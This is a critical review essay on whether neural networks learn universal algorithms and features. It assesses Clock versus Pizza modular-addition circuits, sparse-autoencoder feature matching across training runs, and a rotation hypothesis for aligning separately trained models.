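- **Pizza:** score = |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The Clock gives the right answer a score of 1 for both 10 + 3 and 11 + 2, while the Pizza gives it 0.26 and 0.71. For numbers opposite each other, such as 2 and 8, the midpoint is the centre of the dial, so the Pizza gives every candidate a score of 0. Using several circles helps because two numbers opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. One of Zhong and colleagues' Pizza networks answered 32.8% of sums correctly with only one of its circles kept, and 91.4% with three.

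### Telling the algorithms apart

Zhong and colleagues compared this network with one that had ordinary attention, using two measures. Gradient symmetricity is the average cosine similarity between a score's responses to small changes in the two embeddings. It is 100% for a network that only uses the sum of the embeddings, because such a network responds to both in the same way. Distance irrelevance measures how much the right answers' scores vary among pairs with the same difference *a* − *b*, relative to how much they vary overall. It is 0 if the difference completely determines the score, and close to 1 if the difference hardly matters.

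| Measure | Constant attention (Pizza) | Ordinary attention (Clock) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

Zhong and colleagues also isolated individual circles in the Pizza network and compared the network's scores with both formulas. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance, and the Clock formula about 75%. The two formulas differ only by a factor between 0 and 1, and their correlation is 0.90, so the Clock formula would explain about 80% of the variance even in a network that followed the Pizza formula exactly. The 75% is therefore no evidence for the Clock over the Pizza, though it might have looked like reasonable support for the Clock if nobody had thought of the Pizza. The 95% that Nanda and colleagues reported for the Clock formula is higher than an exact Pizza network would give, so it does count against the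 Pizza formula as a description of their network's scores.

Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks with attention somewhere between constant and ordinary. Most of those with circular embeddings were recognisably Clocks or Pizzas, with a fairly sharp transition from Pizza to Clock as attention became stronger. Wider networks needed stronger attention to become Clocks.

### What the counterexample contradicts

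Both algorithms perform modular addition with perfect accuracy, so accuracy alone does not show which one a network has learned. If small networks can learn different algorithms for such a simple problem, there seems little reason to expect large networks to learn the same algorithm for harder ones.

The main comparison changed the architecture, so it does not count against a universality claim limited to networks that differ only in their random seed. However, Zhong and colleagues found a Pizza in a very wide network with ordinary attention, after several tries. Ordinary attention therefore does not always lead to a Clock, but one network is little evidence of how often changing the seed alone changes the algorithm.

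It may be more damaging that only 34% of Zhong and colleagues' one-layer networks had circular embeddings, and only between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. In others, the numbers lay along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues left the algorithms of these networks for later work. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) nevertheless describes circular structure as "a robust empirical regularity across modular-addition studies". The disagreement may be partly because Zhong and colleagues counted a network as circular only if it scored at least 99.5% on their measure. But most of the debate since then has been about the minority of their networks that met this threshold.

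### One abstract algorithm

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one algorithm. It compares this algorithm to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. Suppose a whole number from 0 to 11 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, and 1 when divided by 4. The first remainder narrows the number to 2, 5, 8 or 11, and the second to 1, 5 or 9, so the number is 5.

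These sets of numbers are cosets, like the ones in the previous section. A prime modulus such as 59 has no useful cosets, so McCracken and colleagues introduce approximate cosets, which are runs of numbers that are close together on a particular circle. A neuron fires when the answer is in its run. Each circle narrows down the possible answers differently, and the output layer combines this information.

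McCracken and colleagues started with the exact theorem. Networks trained with composite moduli seemed to prefer frequencies that divide the modulus, but they often learned only one such frequency, along with others that don't divide it. McCracken and colleagues could see no meaningful difference between neurons with the two kinds of frequency, so they widened the concept of a coset to cover both. In Lakatos's terms this is concept-stretching, which may or may not be an improvement.

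The stretched concept rules out very little by itself. McCracken and colleagues' theorem applies to "simple neurons", whose input is the sum of one wave in *a* and one wave in *b*, both with the same frequency. If *b* is fixed, such a neuron is active over one unbroken run of *a* on its circle, so it has to fire on an approximate coset. The claim that real neurons are simple, however, could have turned out false. They tested it by replacing neurons with fitted waves. In networks without attention, they could replace the neurons in every layer and keep 100% accuracy. In transformers this worked for the first layer, but later layers also needed waves in *a* + *b*, which the Clock computes.

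They also proved that, for a modulus of 59, five random frequencies are enough to give the right answer a lead of at least a tenth of its own score with 90% probability. Each tenfold increase in the modulus adds about two to that number. They then trained networks with a wide range of moduli and found that the number of frequencies grew roughly as the logarithm of the modulus.

This was a new prediction, and it came true. But the theorem assumes that each circle contributes cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) to the score, which is the Clock formula. Someone could have derived the same prediction from the Clock without using approximate cosets, so its success does not favour the new account. McCracken and colleagues also say they don't know why networks learn so few frequencies. Earlier work had found that one-layer networks without a trainable embedding learn about half as many frequencies as there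 are numbers.

The proposal also changes the level of description. McCracken and colleagues compare the Clock and the Pizza to two programs that search a graph in the same order but store their data differently. Two networks can share an algorithm in this sense and still differ in the way Zhong and colleagues reported. If a universality claim does not specify its level of description beforehand, its supporters and critics can both say the evidence supports them.

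### Disc or torus

In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, an overlapping team (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) makes a more direct challenge, arguing that the two kinds of network are nearly the same even at the level where Zhong and colleagues saw a difference. They group all the neurons with the same frequency, instead of studying neurons one at a time, and look at the shape formed by the group's inputs over all pairs of numbers.

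Let θ*a* and θ*b* be the angles of the two numbers on the circle. A simple neuron receives

cos(θ*a* + φ) + cos(θ*b* + ψ),

where φ and ψ, its phases, determine which values of *a* and *b* excite it most. If the two phases are equal, this can be rewritten as

cos φ × (cos θ*a* + cos θ*b*) − sin φ × (sin θ*a* + sin θ*b*).

The two sums in brackets are the same for every neuron in the group and are twice the coordinates of the Pizza's midpoint. The group's inputs therefore form a flat disc. If the phases differ, the neurons depend on all four numbers cos θ*a*, sin θ*a*, cos θ*b* and sin θ*b*. Because the two angles can vary independently, these numbers trace out a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions on the phases, simple neurons always produce either a disc or a torus. The Clock's combined angle cannot appear at this stage because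 computing it requires multiplication.

They tested this on two transformers published by Zhong and colleagues, one labelled a Pizza and the other a Clock. In both networks, a flat disc accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the groups they examined. Nobody had previously described a disc in a Clock network.

They also trained their own networks in four designs. Two were the transformers with constant and ordinary attention. The other two had no attention. One added the embeddings before passing them to the neurons, and the other concatenated them. The main text seems to give a total of 703 networks, but according to the appendices there were 703 of each design, which would make 2,812.

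For each neuron, they recorded the pair (*a*, *b*) that activated it most. A neuron with equal phases should respond most strongly when *a* = *b*. A Clock neuron would respond equally to every pair with the same sum, so its peak would usually fall elsewhere. Most neurons in both kinds of transformer peaked at *a* = *b*, while the peaks in the concatenating networks were much more spread out. The test could therefore have shown that the transformers consisted mostly of Clock neurons, but it did not. It was less likely to reveal a few unusual networks, because neurons from every network of the same design were pooled.

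The table gives the distances between designs as maximum mean discrepancies, which are 0 for identical distributions. The first column of figures compares the locations of the neurons' peaks, and the others compare the two measures Zhong and colleagues introduced.

| Designs compared | Neurons' peaks | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant and ordinary attention | 0.034 | 0.775 | 0.208 |
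| Adding and constant attention | 0.097 | 1.273 | 0.753 |
| Adding and ordinary attention | 0.124 | 0.969 | 0.708 |
| Ordinary attention and concatenating | 0.172 | 1.236 | 1.099 |
| Constant attention and concatenating | 0.199 | 1.350 | 1.226 |
| Adding and concatenating | 0.289 | 1.347 | 1.249 |

All these differences are statistically significant, including the distance of 0.034 between the two kinds of transformer (a figure caption in the same paper gives 0.024). But with 20,000 points sampled from each design, even a trivial difference would be detectable, so the size of a difference matters more than its significance. The two transformers are very close in the location of their peaks.

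### What the replies leave unexplained

The second column of figures is harder to reconcile with the claim that the two transformers are nearly the same. On gradient symmetricity they are closer to each other than to the other designs, but they are still 0.775 apart, which the paper's table labels a very strong difference. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues point out that neither of the older measures can always tell the two apart. That is a good reason not to use those measures to classify individual networks, but it doesn't explain why the averages differ so much.

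They suggest that both measures mainly detect whether neurons have unequal phases. This fits the adding and concatenating networks, which are at opposite extremes. But phases are almost equally aligned in the two transformers, so the small difference between them seems unlikely to explain why their gradients differ so much. In an appendix, they report that some neurons in the transformers with ordinary attention also contain a wave in *a* + *b*, and they describe attention as a weak source of the multiplication that the Clock needs. This might explain the difference. The gradients may also differ because they measure responses to small changes in the embeddings, including changes that no actual number would produce.

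The scores present a similar problem for the disc account. If the neurons' inputs form a disc, moving the midpoint halfway to the centre halves each neuron's input and, apart from the effect of bias terms, every score. A single circle should therefore show the Pizza's dependence on *a* − *b*. In a complete network, circles with different frequencies could hide this dependence by compensating for one another. But when Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in their Clock network, its accuracy still did not depend on *a* − *b*.

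Differences in training make the comparison less certain. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues used a different optimiser from Zhong and colleagues, and they trained their ordinary-attention networks at three times the learning rate of their constant-attention ones. The two downloaded networks avoid this problem, but they are a small sample and provide no evidence about the networks without circular embeddings.

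The replies do establish that Zhong and colleagues were probably wrong about where the Clock adds its angles. They had said that attention adds them, but in the network they published, the neurons after attention receive something very close to a Pizza's midpoint. Nanda and colleagues had said only that the attention layer and the neurons together compute the sum, which is easier to reconcile with the disc.

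### Progress or rescue

This part of the reply is progressive by Lakatos's standards. It correctly predicted a disc in networks where other researchers expected a combined angle. The prediction followed from a general account of the neurons and could have failed on networks that the team had not trained.

The defence of universality is weaker. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that concatenating networks form a torus and the other designs form a disc. They observe that the disc is a linear projection of the torus, which means that adding up the torus's coordinates in a fixed way produces the disc. They then ask whether universality means that networks learn "either a universal manifold, or linear projections of it", where a manifold is a smooth shape such as a disc or a torus. With this wording, the concatenating networks no longer count as an exception. Zhong and colleagues had already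 called the results for such networks "radically different" in 2023, so the new wording accommodates a known difference.

The restated claim can still be refuted. A linear projection of the torus contains no products of the two inputs, so a network whose first-layer neurons received the Clock's combined angle would contradict it. So would a network that did not represent numbers on circles, if the claim covers such networks. But the claim allows any fixed weighted sum of the torus's four coordinates, so even a network whose first layer ignored *b* would satisfy it, although that network could not do modular addition.

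Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also suggest that all four designs carry out the same map from a torus to a circle. This is even less informative, because modular addition is itself such a map, so any network that starts with circular embeddings and gets the right answers must carry it out in some form. The shared map therefore shows that training succeeded, but not whether the networks reach those answers in the same way.

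The restatement could become progressive if it predicted which designs produce which shape. The disc is easy to predict for the network that adds its embeddings, because its neurons never receive the two numbers separately. A harder test would be predicting the shape for an untried architecture and explaining how far its neurons' phases should differ. Until someone does this, the concatenating networks remain a counterexample to the claim that all architectures learn the same representation.

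*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) offers a more convincing rescue, for networks trained on modular multiplication. These networks seemed to use nearly every frequency, which suggested a different and messier algorithm. The paper attributes this to the analysis, which had arranged the numbers in their usual order. If they are listed as powers of a single number instead, multiplying them means adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for example, the first six powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. Since 2 is the second power and 6 is the third, their product is the fifth, which is 5. When the analysis used this order, the embeddings had only a few frequencies and the neurons fell into clear groups. This rescue is more convincing than adding the phrase "or linear projections of it" because it revealed structure that the old analysis had missed, while the phrase only reclassifies structure that researchers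 had already seen.

### Addition in language models

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, conclude that three mid-sized language models represent numbers on helices, which are circles stretched out along a line, and add them with the Clock algorithm. If so, a mechanism found in a toy model also appears in models trained on ordinary text. But Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, argue that language models typically run several mechanisms in parallel. Models may therefore use other mechanisms for the same sums, so finding a Clock in two models does not show that both depend on it equally.

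Periodic patterns in a model's embeddings are weak evidence of such a mechanism. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined the embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999 in many kinds of model and found strong patterns with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in all of them. The same patterns appeared in a simple count of how often each number occurs in the training text, so finding them in a network is not a severe test of whether it has learned arithmetic.

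A more demanding test is whether a simple classifier can read a number's last digit from its embedding. Suppose a network represents each number by its last digit plus 100 times its remaining digits, so that 13 becomes 103 and 23 becomes 203. These values have a pattern with a period of 10, but no simple cut separates the numbers ending in 3, because they are scattered among the others. On a scale from 0 (chance) to 100 (perfect), Fu and colleagues' transformer scored 85. An LSTM, an older type of network, scored about 0 after training on the same text, even though its periodic pattern was stronger. When Fu and colleagues replaced the numbers in the text with random ones that had the same overall frequencies, the transformer also fell to chance, but the periodic pattern remained.

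Fu and colleagues also trained transformers only on addition. When the numbers were long enough to need several tokens, all four runs (two optimisers with two seeds each) learned embeddings from which the classifier could read remainders. When every number fitted into one token, the representations varied with the seed and the optimiser. Fu and colleagues explain that splitting a long number into three-digit tokens forces the network to add modulo 1,000, whereas single-token sums impose no modulus. This gives a reason to expect universality for multi-token numbers but not for single-token ones. The evidence for universality in the multi-token case is still thin. Even if the classifier is perfectly reliable, the claim that more than 80% of such runs converge has a severity of only 0.59 after four successes in four runs.

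Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, tested whether a language model uses its circular representations to add. Llama-3.1-8B represents the months in a circle, but it works out "six months after August" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converting 14 to February. Results from small networks suggest that it would add modulo 12 instead. When the researchers copied the relevant activations from a question about months into an ordinary sum, the model never answered with a month, and in more than 60% of cases it gave the predicted total or that total plus 100.

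The same 28 neurons in one layer do this addition for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. They work with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers, and ablating them reduced accuracy on plain sums from 95% to 24%. The model therefore uses one mechanism for several tasks, but not the one a researcher would infer from its circle of months alone.

Feucht and colleagues do not assume that other models have this mechanism, and a smaller relative of the model may lack part of it. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge to Meaning as Use* (2026) examines a version of Llama-3.2-1B fine-tuned on arithmetic. The last digits of the two numbers being added could be read from its activations, but the last digit of their sum was almost absent. The same paper cites Nikankin and colleagues, who found that language models do arithmetic with a "bag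 of heuristics" spread over many neurons instead of a general algorithm. That description may be compatible with the 28 neurons in the larger model, since a neuron that fires only for odd sums could count as a heuristic or as part of a circle with period 2.

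## Features that fail to match across training runs

Researchers could compare the addition networks by working out a formula for each one. Language models represent far too many things for that, so comparisons between them often begin with lists of features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). If the lists for two language models don't match, the models may differ, or the SAEs may have learned different features from similar models. Training two SAEs on the same language model shows how much mismatch the SAEs cause by themselves.

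### How an SAE works

At each layer, a language model represents a token as a list of numbers, its activation vector. In Llama 3 8B this list has 4,096 numbers. An SAE converts it into a much longer list that is mostly zeros, then converts that list back:

1. The encoder gives every feature in the SAE's dictionary a score, which is a weighted sum of the activation numbers plus a constant.
2. Most of the scores become zero. A TopK SAE keeps only the *k* largest. A ReLU SAE replaces negative scores with zero, and a penalty during training pushes the others down.
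3. The decoder multiplies each remaining score by that feature's direction and adds up the results.

Suppose the activation vectors have only two numbers, and a TopK SAE with *k* = 1 has three features with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Its encoder uses these directions as its weights. The vector (3.6, 4.8) gets the scores 3.6, 4.8 and 6. The SAE keeps only the largest score, 6, and rebuilds the vector exactly, since 6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.6, 4.8).

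Two SAEs list their features in different orders, so researchers have to pair the features up before comparing them. They usually match features by cosine similarity, and a common threshold is 0.7, which allows two directions to differ by up to 46 degrees. This threshold is well above what chance would produce, because random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. Jedryszek and Crook (2026) point out in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* that the average cosine similarity between random directions in 512 dimensions (ignoring its sign) is about 0.035. Even the best match among 4,096 random directions would typically reach only about 0.16.

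The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Suppose feature A1 has a similarity of 0.9 with B1 and 0.8 with B2, while A2 has 0.8 with B1 and 0.1 with B2. Pairing A1 with B1, its closest match, leaves A2 with B2, for a total of 1.0. The algorithm instead pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, for a total of 1.6.

### Two SAEs on one network

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on one layer of Pythia 160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both and varied only the random starting weights. They then matched features between the two SAEs twice, once by encoder weights and once by decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

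By this rule, the two SAEs shared 42% of their features. SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared only about 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained seven more SAEs on the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in an average SAE still had no match in any of the other eight.

Many unmatched features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model's description of it predicted its activity well. The nearest feature in the other SAE responded to single characters inside longer words. A researcher who had trained only that SAE might have concluded that Pythia has no feature for those country names.

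Even if two networks had identical features, researchers who trained a separate SAE on each might find only 30–42% of the features in common.

The match rate also depends heavily on the kind of SAE. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap fell with larger dictionaries and more features active at a time, and rose with longer training. ReLU SAEs shared more features across runs than TopK SAEs did. Earlier studies found that SAEs trained on GPT-2 shared over 90% of their features, but those were ReLU SAEs with smaller dictionaries.

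*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* compares several SAE designs on the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. They include HierarchicalTopK SAEs, which are trained to work at several values of *k*, and JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a separate activation threshold for each feature. A feature counts as stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other training runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%.

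| SAE design | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The ReLU SAEs were the most consistent across training runs but reconstructed the activations least accurately. Someone who wanted to find universal features could get higher consistency just by choosing ReLU SAEs.

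Jedryszek and Crook raised consistency in another way, by penalising large weights during training. Without the penalty, TopK SAEs trained on Pythia-70M from different seeds shared fewer than 2% of their features. With it, they shared about 35% of the features still in use, but in one setting the number in use fell from 16,384 to 1,699. The penalty may have helped mainly by shrinking the dictionary, as Jedryszek and Crook suspect.

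Features may also match across two SAEs because both started training with the same random directions, even if nothing in the activations would make them match. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection had started from the same random seed. They suggest that this may explain why another team had matched features successfully between SAEs from neighbouring layers.

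Good reconstruction doesn't show that two SAEs have the same features either. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of training data while keeping the language model and the SAE's settings the same. SAEs trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed activations almost as well as those trained on 500 million. But for one SAE design on Gemma-2-2B, only 2.2% of the features matched under Paulo and Belrose's rule. With 50 million tokens, 28.9% matched.

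### Unstable features and shared subspaces

A feature may fail to reappear because two SAEs have divided the same space differently. Suppose a network uses three dimensions, and one SAE describes them with the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Another SAE uses (2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (2/3, −1/3, 2/3) and (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3), which are also mutually perpendicular. No direction in the first set has a cosine similarity above 0.67 with any in the second, so nothing matches at a threshold of 0.7, even though both sets span the same space.

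*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* investigates this possibility with 96 TopK SAEs trained on GPT-2, using the same billion tokens in the same order. For each feature in one SAE, the researchers counted how many of the other 95 had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of them. This matching rule is looser than Paulo and Belrose's because it ignores the encoder and lets several features match the same feature in another SAE.

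Removing unstable features did much less damage to the SAE's reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than removing stable ones. This was true even though the researchers removed four unstable features for every stable one, because unstable features were active on only 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable features. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable features and 11% of those of stable ones. A typical unstable feature responded to words starting with "wr", while a typical stable one responded to reflexive pronouns.

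To test whether the unstable features share a subspace, the researchers took those from one SAE and found the directions along which they varied most. The space spanned by these directions contained nearly as much of the unstable features from the other SAEs as of those from the first. Because the researchers found the subspace using one training run and tested it on others, the result is more than a description fitted afterwards.

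But the overlap is hard to judge because the researchers give no chance baseline for GPT-2 itself. They estimate that the unstable features have an effective dimension of 59–65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, or roughly 450 to 500. A random vector would have about 59–65% of its squared length inside a subspace of that size. A high overlap might also arise because all the SAEs concentrate on directions in which GPT-2's activations vary a lot.

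Better evidence comes from a classifier that predicts from a feature's direction alone whether it is unstable. The researchers trained the classifier on one SAE and applied it to another, where it did almost as well. Its F1 score, which is 1 only if it finds every unstable feature and flags no stable ones, was about 0.7. Labeling every feature unstable would score about 0.2 or less. Unstable features therefore tend to lie in the same region from one run to the next.

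The researchers also built artificial data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Different SAEs nearly always recovered the other 80, but a feature in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that a crowded subspace can cause instability but, as the researchers acknowledge, not that every unstable feature in GPT-2 arises this way.

### Comparing separately trained networks

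Cosine similarity is a poor way to compare features from different networks, because each network may use its own coordinates. Researchers can instead correlate the features' activations on the same text, as Li and colleagues did with neurons' activations on the same photographs.

Gurnee and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared individual neurons across GPT-2 models trained from five random seeds. Only 1–5% were universal, meaning that neurons in the other models consistently activated on the same inputs. They counted a neuron as universal only if its correlations with neurons in the other models were well above those obtained after randomly rotating the other models' neurons. This is strong evidence against the claim that most neurons recur across seeds, but the models may still share features, since one neuron can respond to several unrelated features.

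SAE features have matched across training runs better than neurons. In two one-layer transformers trained from different seeds, the median feature's activations had a correlation of 0.72 with those of its counterpart in the other model, compared with 0.46 for the median neuron. Researchers reported at ICLR 2025 that most features were also similar between a transformer and Mamba, an architecture that carries a running summary of the text instead of using attention.

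Those results support a universality claim that covers different architectures. How strongly they support it depends on the match rate between SAEs trained on a single network and the null baseline from untrained networks. If 60% of features match between two trained networks, that is strong evidence when the single-network rate is 65% and the baseline is 10%, but weak evidence when they are 95% and 55%.

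### Four thresholds set in advance

In the preprint *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, independent researcher McCann (2026) tried to make universality easier to refute by fixing numerical thresholds before looking at the results. The first experiments used a small transformer with 104,448 weights that takes sequences of three kinds of bracket and outputs how deeply the brackets are nested and whether the sequence is valid.

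McCann described how one trained network works and tested the description in four ways. The behavioural test compares output probabilities using KL divergence, which is 0 when they are identical. The parametric test compares weights after searching for the best alignment, because shuffling a network's attention heads or rotating its internal coordinates can change the weights without changing what the network computes. The causal and predictive tests compare the predicted and measured effects of ablating the network's components.

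McCann then applied the same description to four networks trained from other seeds:

| Test | Threshold | Same network | Four other seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural (KL divergence) | below 0.0001 | 0.00017 | 0.00002–0.00019; three of four pass |
| Parametric (largest weight error) | below 0.001 | 0 | 0.26–0.30 |
| Causal (correlation) | above 0.99 | 0.9996 | 0.52–0.69 |
| Predictive (correlation) | above 0.99 | 0.9997 | 0.52–0.69 |

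The tests passed in the third column had no severity, as McCann acknowledges. The "description" was the trained network itself with labels attached, so its weights could not differ from the network's. The ablation predictions came from integrated gradients, a method that adds up a component's gradients along a path between its average activation and its actual one. This sum is mathematically identical to the effect of replacing the activation with its average, which is what McCann measured.

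McCann originally planned to predict the effects from the gradient at a single point. In the five networks, those predictions correlated with the measured effects at between −0.63 and 0.59. McCann kept the threshold of 0.99 after changing the method, but the new predictions were almost certain to reach it.

The comparisons between seeds could have failed, and most of them did. The networks behaved almost identically, but their weights differed by over 250 times the permitted amount, and ablating the same component had different effects in different networks. The causal and predictive tests were the same measurement here, so they count as one failure. The networks failed to match even though all four had copied their input and output weights from the original network and kept them fixed, which should have made a match easier. In these networks, strong universality of weights and circuits is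 false by McCann's own standards.

### The rotation hypothesis

McCann then proposed that the networks learn the same features but use coordinates that differ by a rotation. Suppose one network represents France as (1, 0) and Spain as (0, 1), while another represents them as (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The two vectors for France are perpendicular, as are the two for Spain. Rotating the second network's vectors a quarter turn clockwise makes them match the first's.

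A transformer's residual stream is a vector that each layer reads and adds to. Rotating this vector and adjusting the weights that read from it and write to it would leave the output essentially the same. Training from different random weights could therefore lead to different coordinates, which is a good reason to expect features not to match across runs.

To test the idea, McCann trained an SAE on one network and applied it to the activations of another. Its reconstructions were worse than always predicting the average activation, so the explained variance was negative. McCann then used orthogonal Procrustes to find the rotation (possibly with a reflection) that brought the second network's activations closest to the first's on the same text. After this alignment, the SAE explained 97.6–99.0% of the variance in the bracket networks, and 96.5–98.7% in another set of bracket networks that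 shared no weights.

The method also worked on nine Pythia-70m models trained from different seeds. McCann compared eight of them with the ninth at seven points in the network. The average explained variance at these points ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 before rotation and from 0.85 to 0.99 afterwards.

McCann also claims that the rotations are completely random. If they are, the distance between each rotation matrix and the identity matrix (the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their entries) should be about √(2 × 512) = 32. The average distance was 31.99, and the rotation angles also had the expected distribution.

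### Earlier work and a puzzling match rate

McCann presents the hypothesis as a correction to earlier work. According to the preprint, researchers had inferred universality from decoder directions with cosine similarities in the high 0.9s. McCann found a similar pattern in the Pythia models, where at least 99% of features at intermediate layers had a counterpart with a similarity above 0.5, and the best matches had an average similarity of 0.91–0.93.

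This account of the earlier work is inaccurate. One of the cited studies, the comparison of one-layer transformers, correlated activations, and another examined a single model, Claude 3 Sonnet. McCann also cites Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, as relying on decoder similarity. They actually paired features by activation correlation and then used measures that rotation does not affect, because they expected each model to have its own coordinates. Some of their models had activation vectors of different lengths (512 and 768 numbers), so cosine similarity between them is undefined. The idea that features might match only after a rotation was therefore not new. McCann does not cite Paulo and Belrose, whose low match rates contradict the supposed consensus.

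McCann's match rate is also hard to reconcile with the hypothesis. If a random rotation separated two Pythia models, their decoder directions should match no better than random ones. With 4,096 features in 512 dimensions, the average best match should then be about 0.16, but McCann reports 0.91–0.93. Jedryszek and Crook found an average of at most 0.32 even between SAEs trained on the same Pythia-70M model, although they used a different SAE design and a larger dictionary.

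McCann's SAEs may have matched because they all started from the same random directions and did not move far from them. They had little data to learn from, since McCann used 65,536 tokens for training and evaluation, compared with Paulo and Belrose's 8 billion. McCann does not report the SAEs' starting weights. If this explanation is right, the high match rate is not evidence about the language models, and the SAEs' failure to transfer is unsurprising.

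### Whether the repair is progressive

The rotation hypothesis is a better response to the mismatched networks than calling them flukes. It follows from how transformers work, and the improvement found in the bracket networks appeared again in Pythia, a very different model. In Lakatos's terms, the hypothesis made a new prediction that came true. How much credit it deserves depends on whether the improvement would have appeared even if the hypothesis were false.

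McCann's own baseline suggests that a rotation might restore most of the reconstruction merely by lining up the main directions of variation. The SAEs for the bracket networks explained 94–98% of the variance of random noise with the same average and overall pattern of variation as real activations. This is nearly as high as the 97.6–99.0% they explained for rotated activations, even though the noise contains no features. McCann used the baseline to show how badly the SAEs transferred without rotation, but it is just as relevant to how well they transferred with it.

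The fit is also flexible, because a rotation in 512 dimensions has 130,816 adjustable numbers (512 × 511 / 2). McCann does not describe fitting the rotation on one batch of text and testing it on another, or fitting one to untrained networks. Overfitting may not be severe with tens of thousands of tokens, but untrained networks might also align fairly well because they receive the same words.

If two networks had unrelated features and unrelated coordinates, the best-fitting rotation between them would also look random. The randomness of the rotations therefore does not show that the features are the same, and McCann's statistical test has little or no severity as a test of universality.

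McCann got a more informative result by applying one SAE to two Pythia models and correlating each feature's activations on the same text. Using a single SAE avoids the problem that Paulo and Belrose found, since there is no second dictionary to match. Rotation raised the average correlation from between 0.01 and 0.08, depending on the layer, to between 0.25 and 0.44. The share of features with a correlation above 0.5 rose from at most 8% to between 15% and 51%. Rotation recovers something that the networks have in common, but in most layers fewer than half of the features may recur by this measure. McCann calls what remains "a small residual", which seems to understate it.

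The hypothesis also fails to explain the failed tests that led to it. McCann's comparison of weights had already allowed for rotation, and the weights still did not match. The ablation results are a more serious problem. If one network were a rotated copy of another, ablating corresponding components would change both networks' outputs by the same amount, so the correlation between the effects should be close to 1. It was only 0.52–0.69. McCann's search may have paired the wrong attention heads, which would lower the correlation. Otherwise, computation is divided differently among the components of each network, and no rotation of the residual stream can make their circuits the same.

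In a companion post, *Features of SAEs are universal*, McCann says the hypothesis would be false if rotation failed to improve reconstruction for a pair of much larger models. This test would be very easy to pass, because reconstruction without rotation is often worse than predicting the average, and the fitting method can always leave the coordinates unchanged if no rotation brings the activations closer.

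The post also contains a much better test, which uses steering vectors, directions that researchers add to a model's activations to change its output, for instance to make it more positive. McCann took three vectors from one Pythia model and added them to others without rotating them. They disturbed the other models' output 1.8 to 10 times as much as the original model's. McCann calls these effects "inverted" and says that the hypothesis predicts them. But a random rotation would make a vector nearly perpendicular to its counterpart in another model, so its effect there should be unrelated, not opposite. The measure McCann used on Pythia also cannot reveal a reversal, because it records only how much the output changes.

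If the hypothesis is right, rotating the vectors first should make them produce the intended change in the other models. The post lists this as a prediction, but McCann reports no experiment testing it. Success would be good evidence that those directions have the same function in separately trained networks, especially if rotations fitted to untrained networks or to shuffled text did not work. For now, the hypothesis is a plausible repair that has passed one fairly easy test. That result supports the claim that separately trained networks represent text in partly similar ways, but not the claim that they have the same features or circuits.

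## Do larger models converge on one representation?

Feature matching needs a list of features for each network, and sparse autoencoders can produce different lists even for the same network. Researchers can avoid using these lists by comparing how two networks arrange the same inputs. If both networks place a photograph of a cat closer to a photograph of a dog than to one of a bus, their arrangements are similar in that respect, whatever features they use. Rotating a network's coordinates doesn't affect this comparison, because rotation leaves the distances between inputs unchanged. But the comparison provides little evidence about mechanisms, since two networks could arrange inputs alike and still compute with different circuits.

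### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

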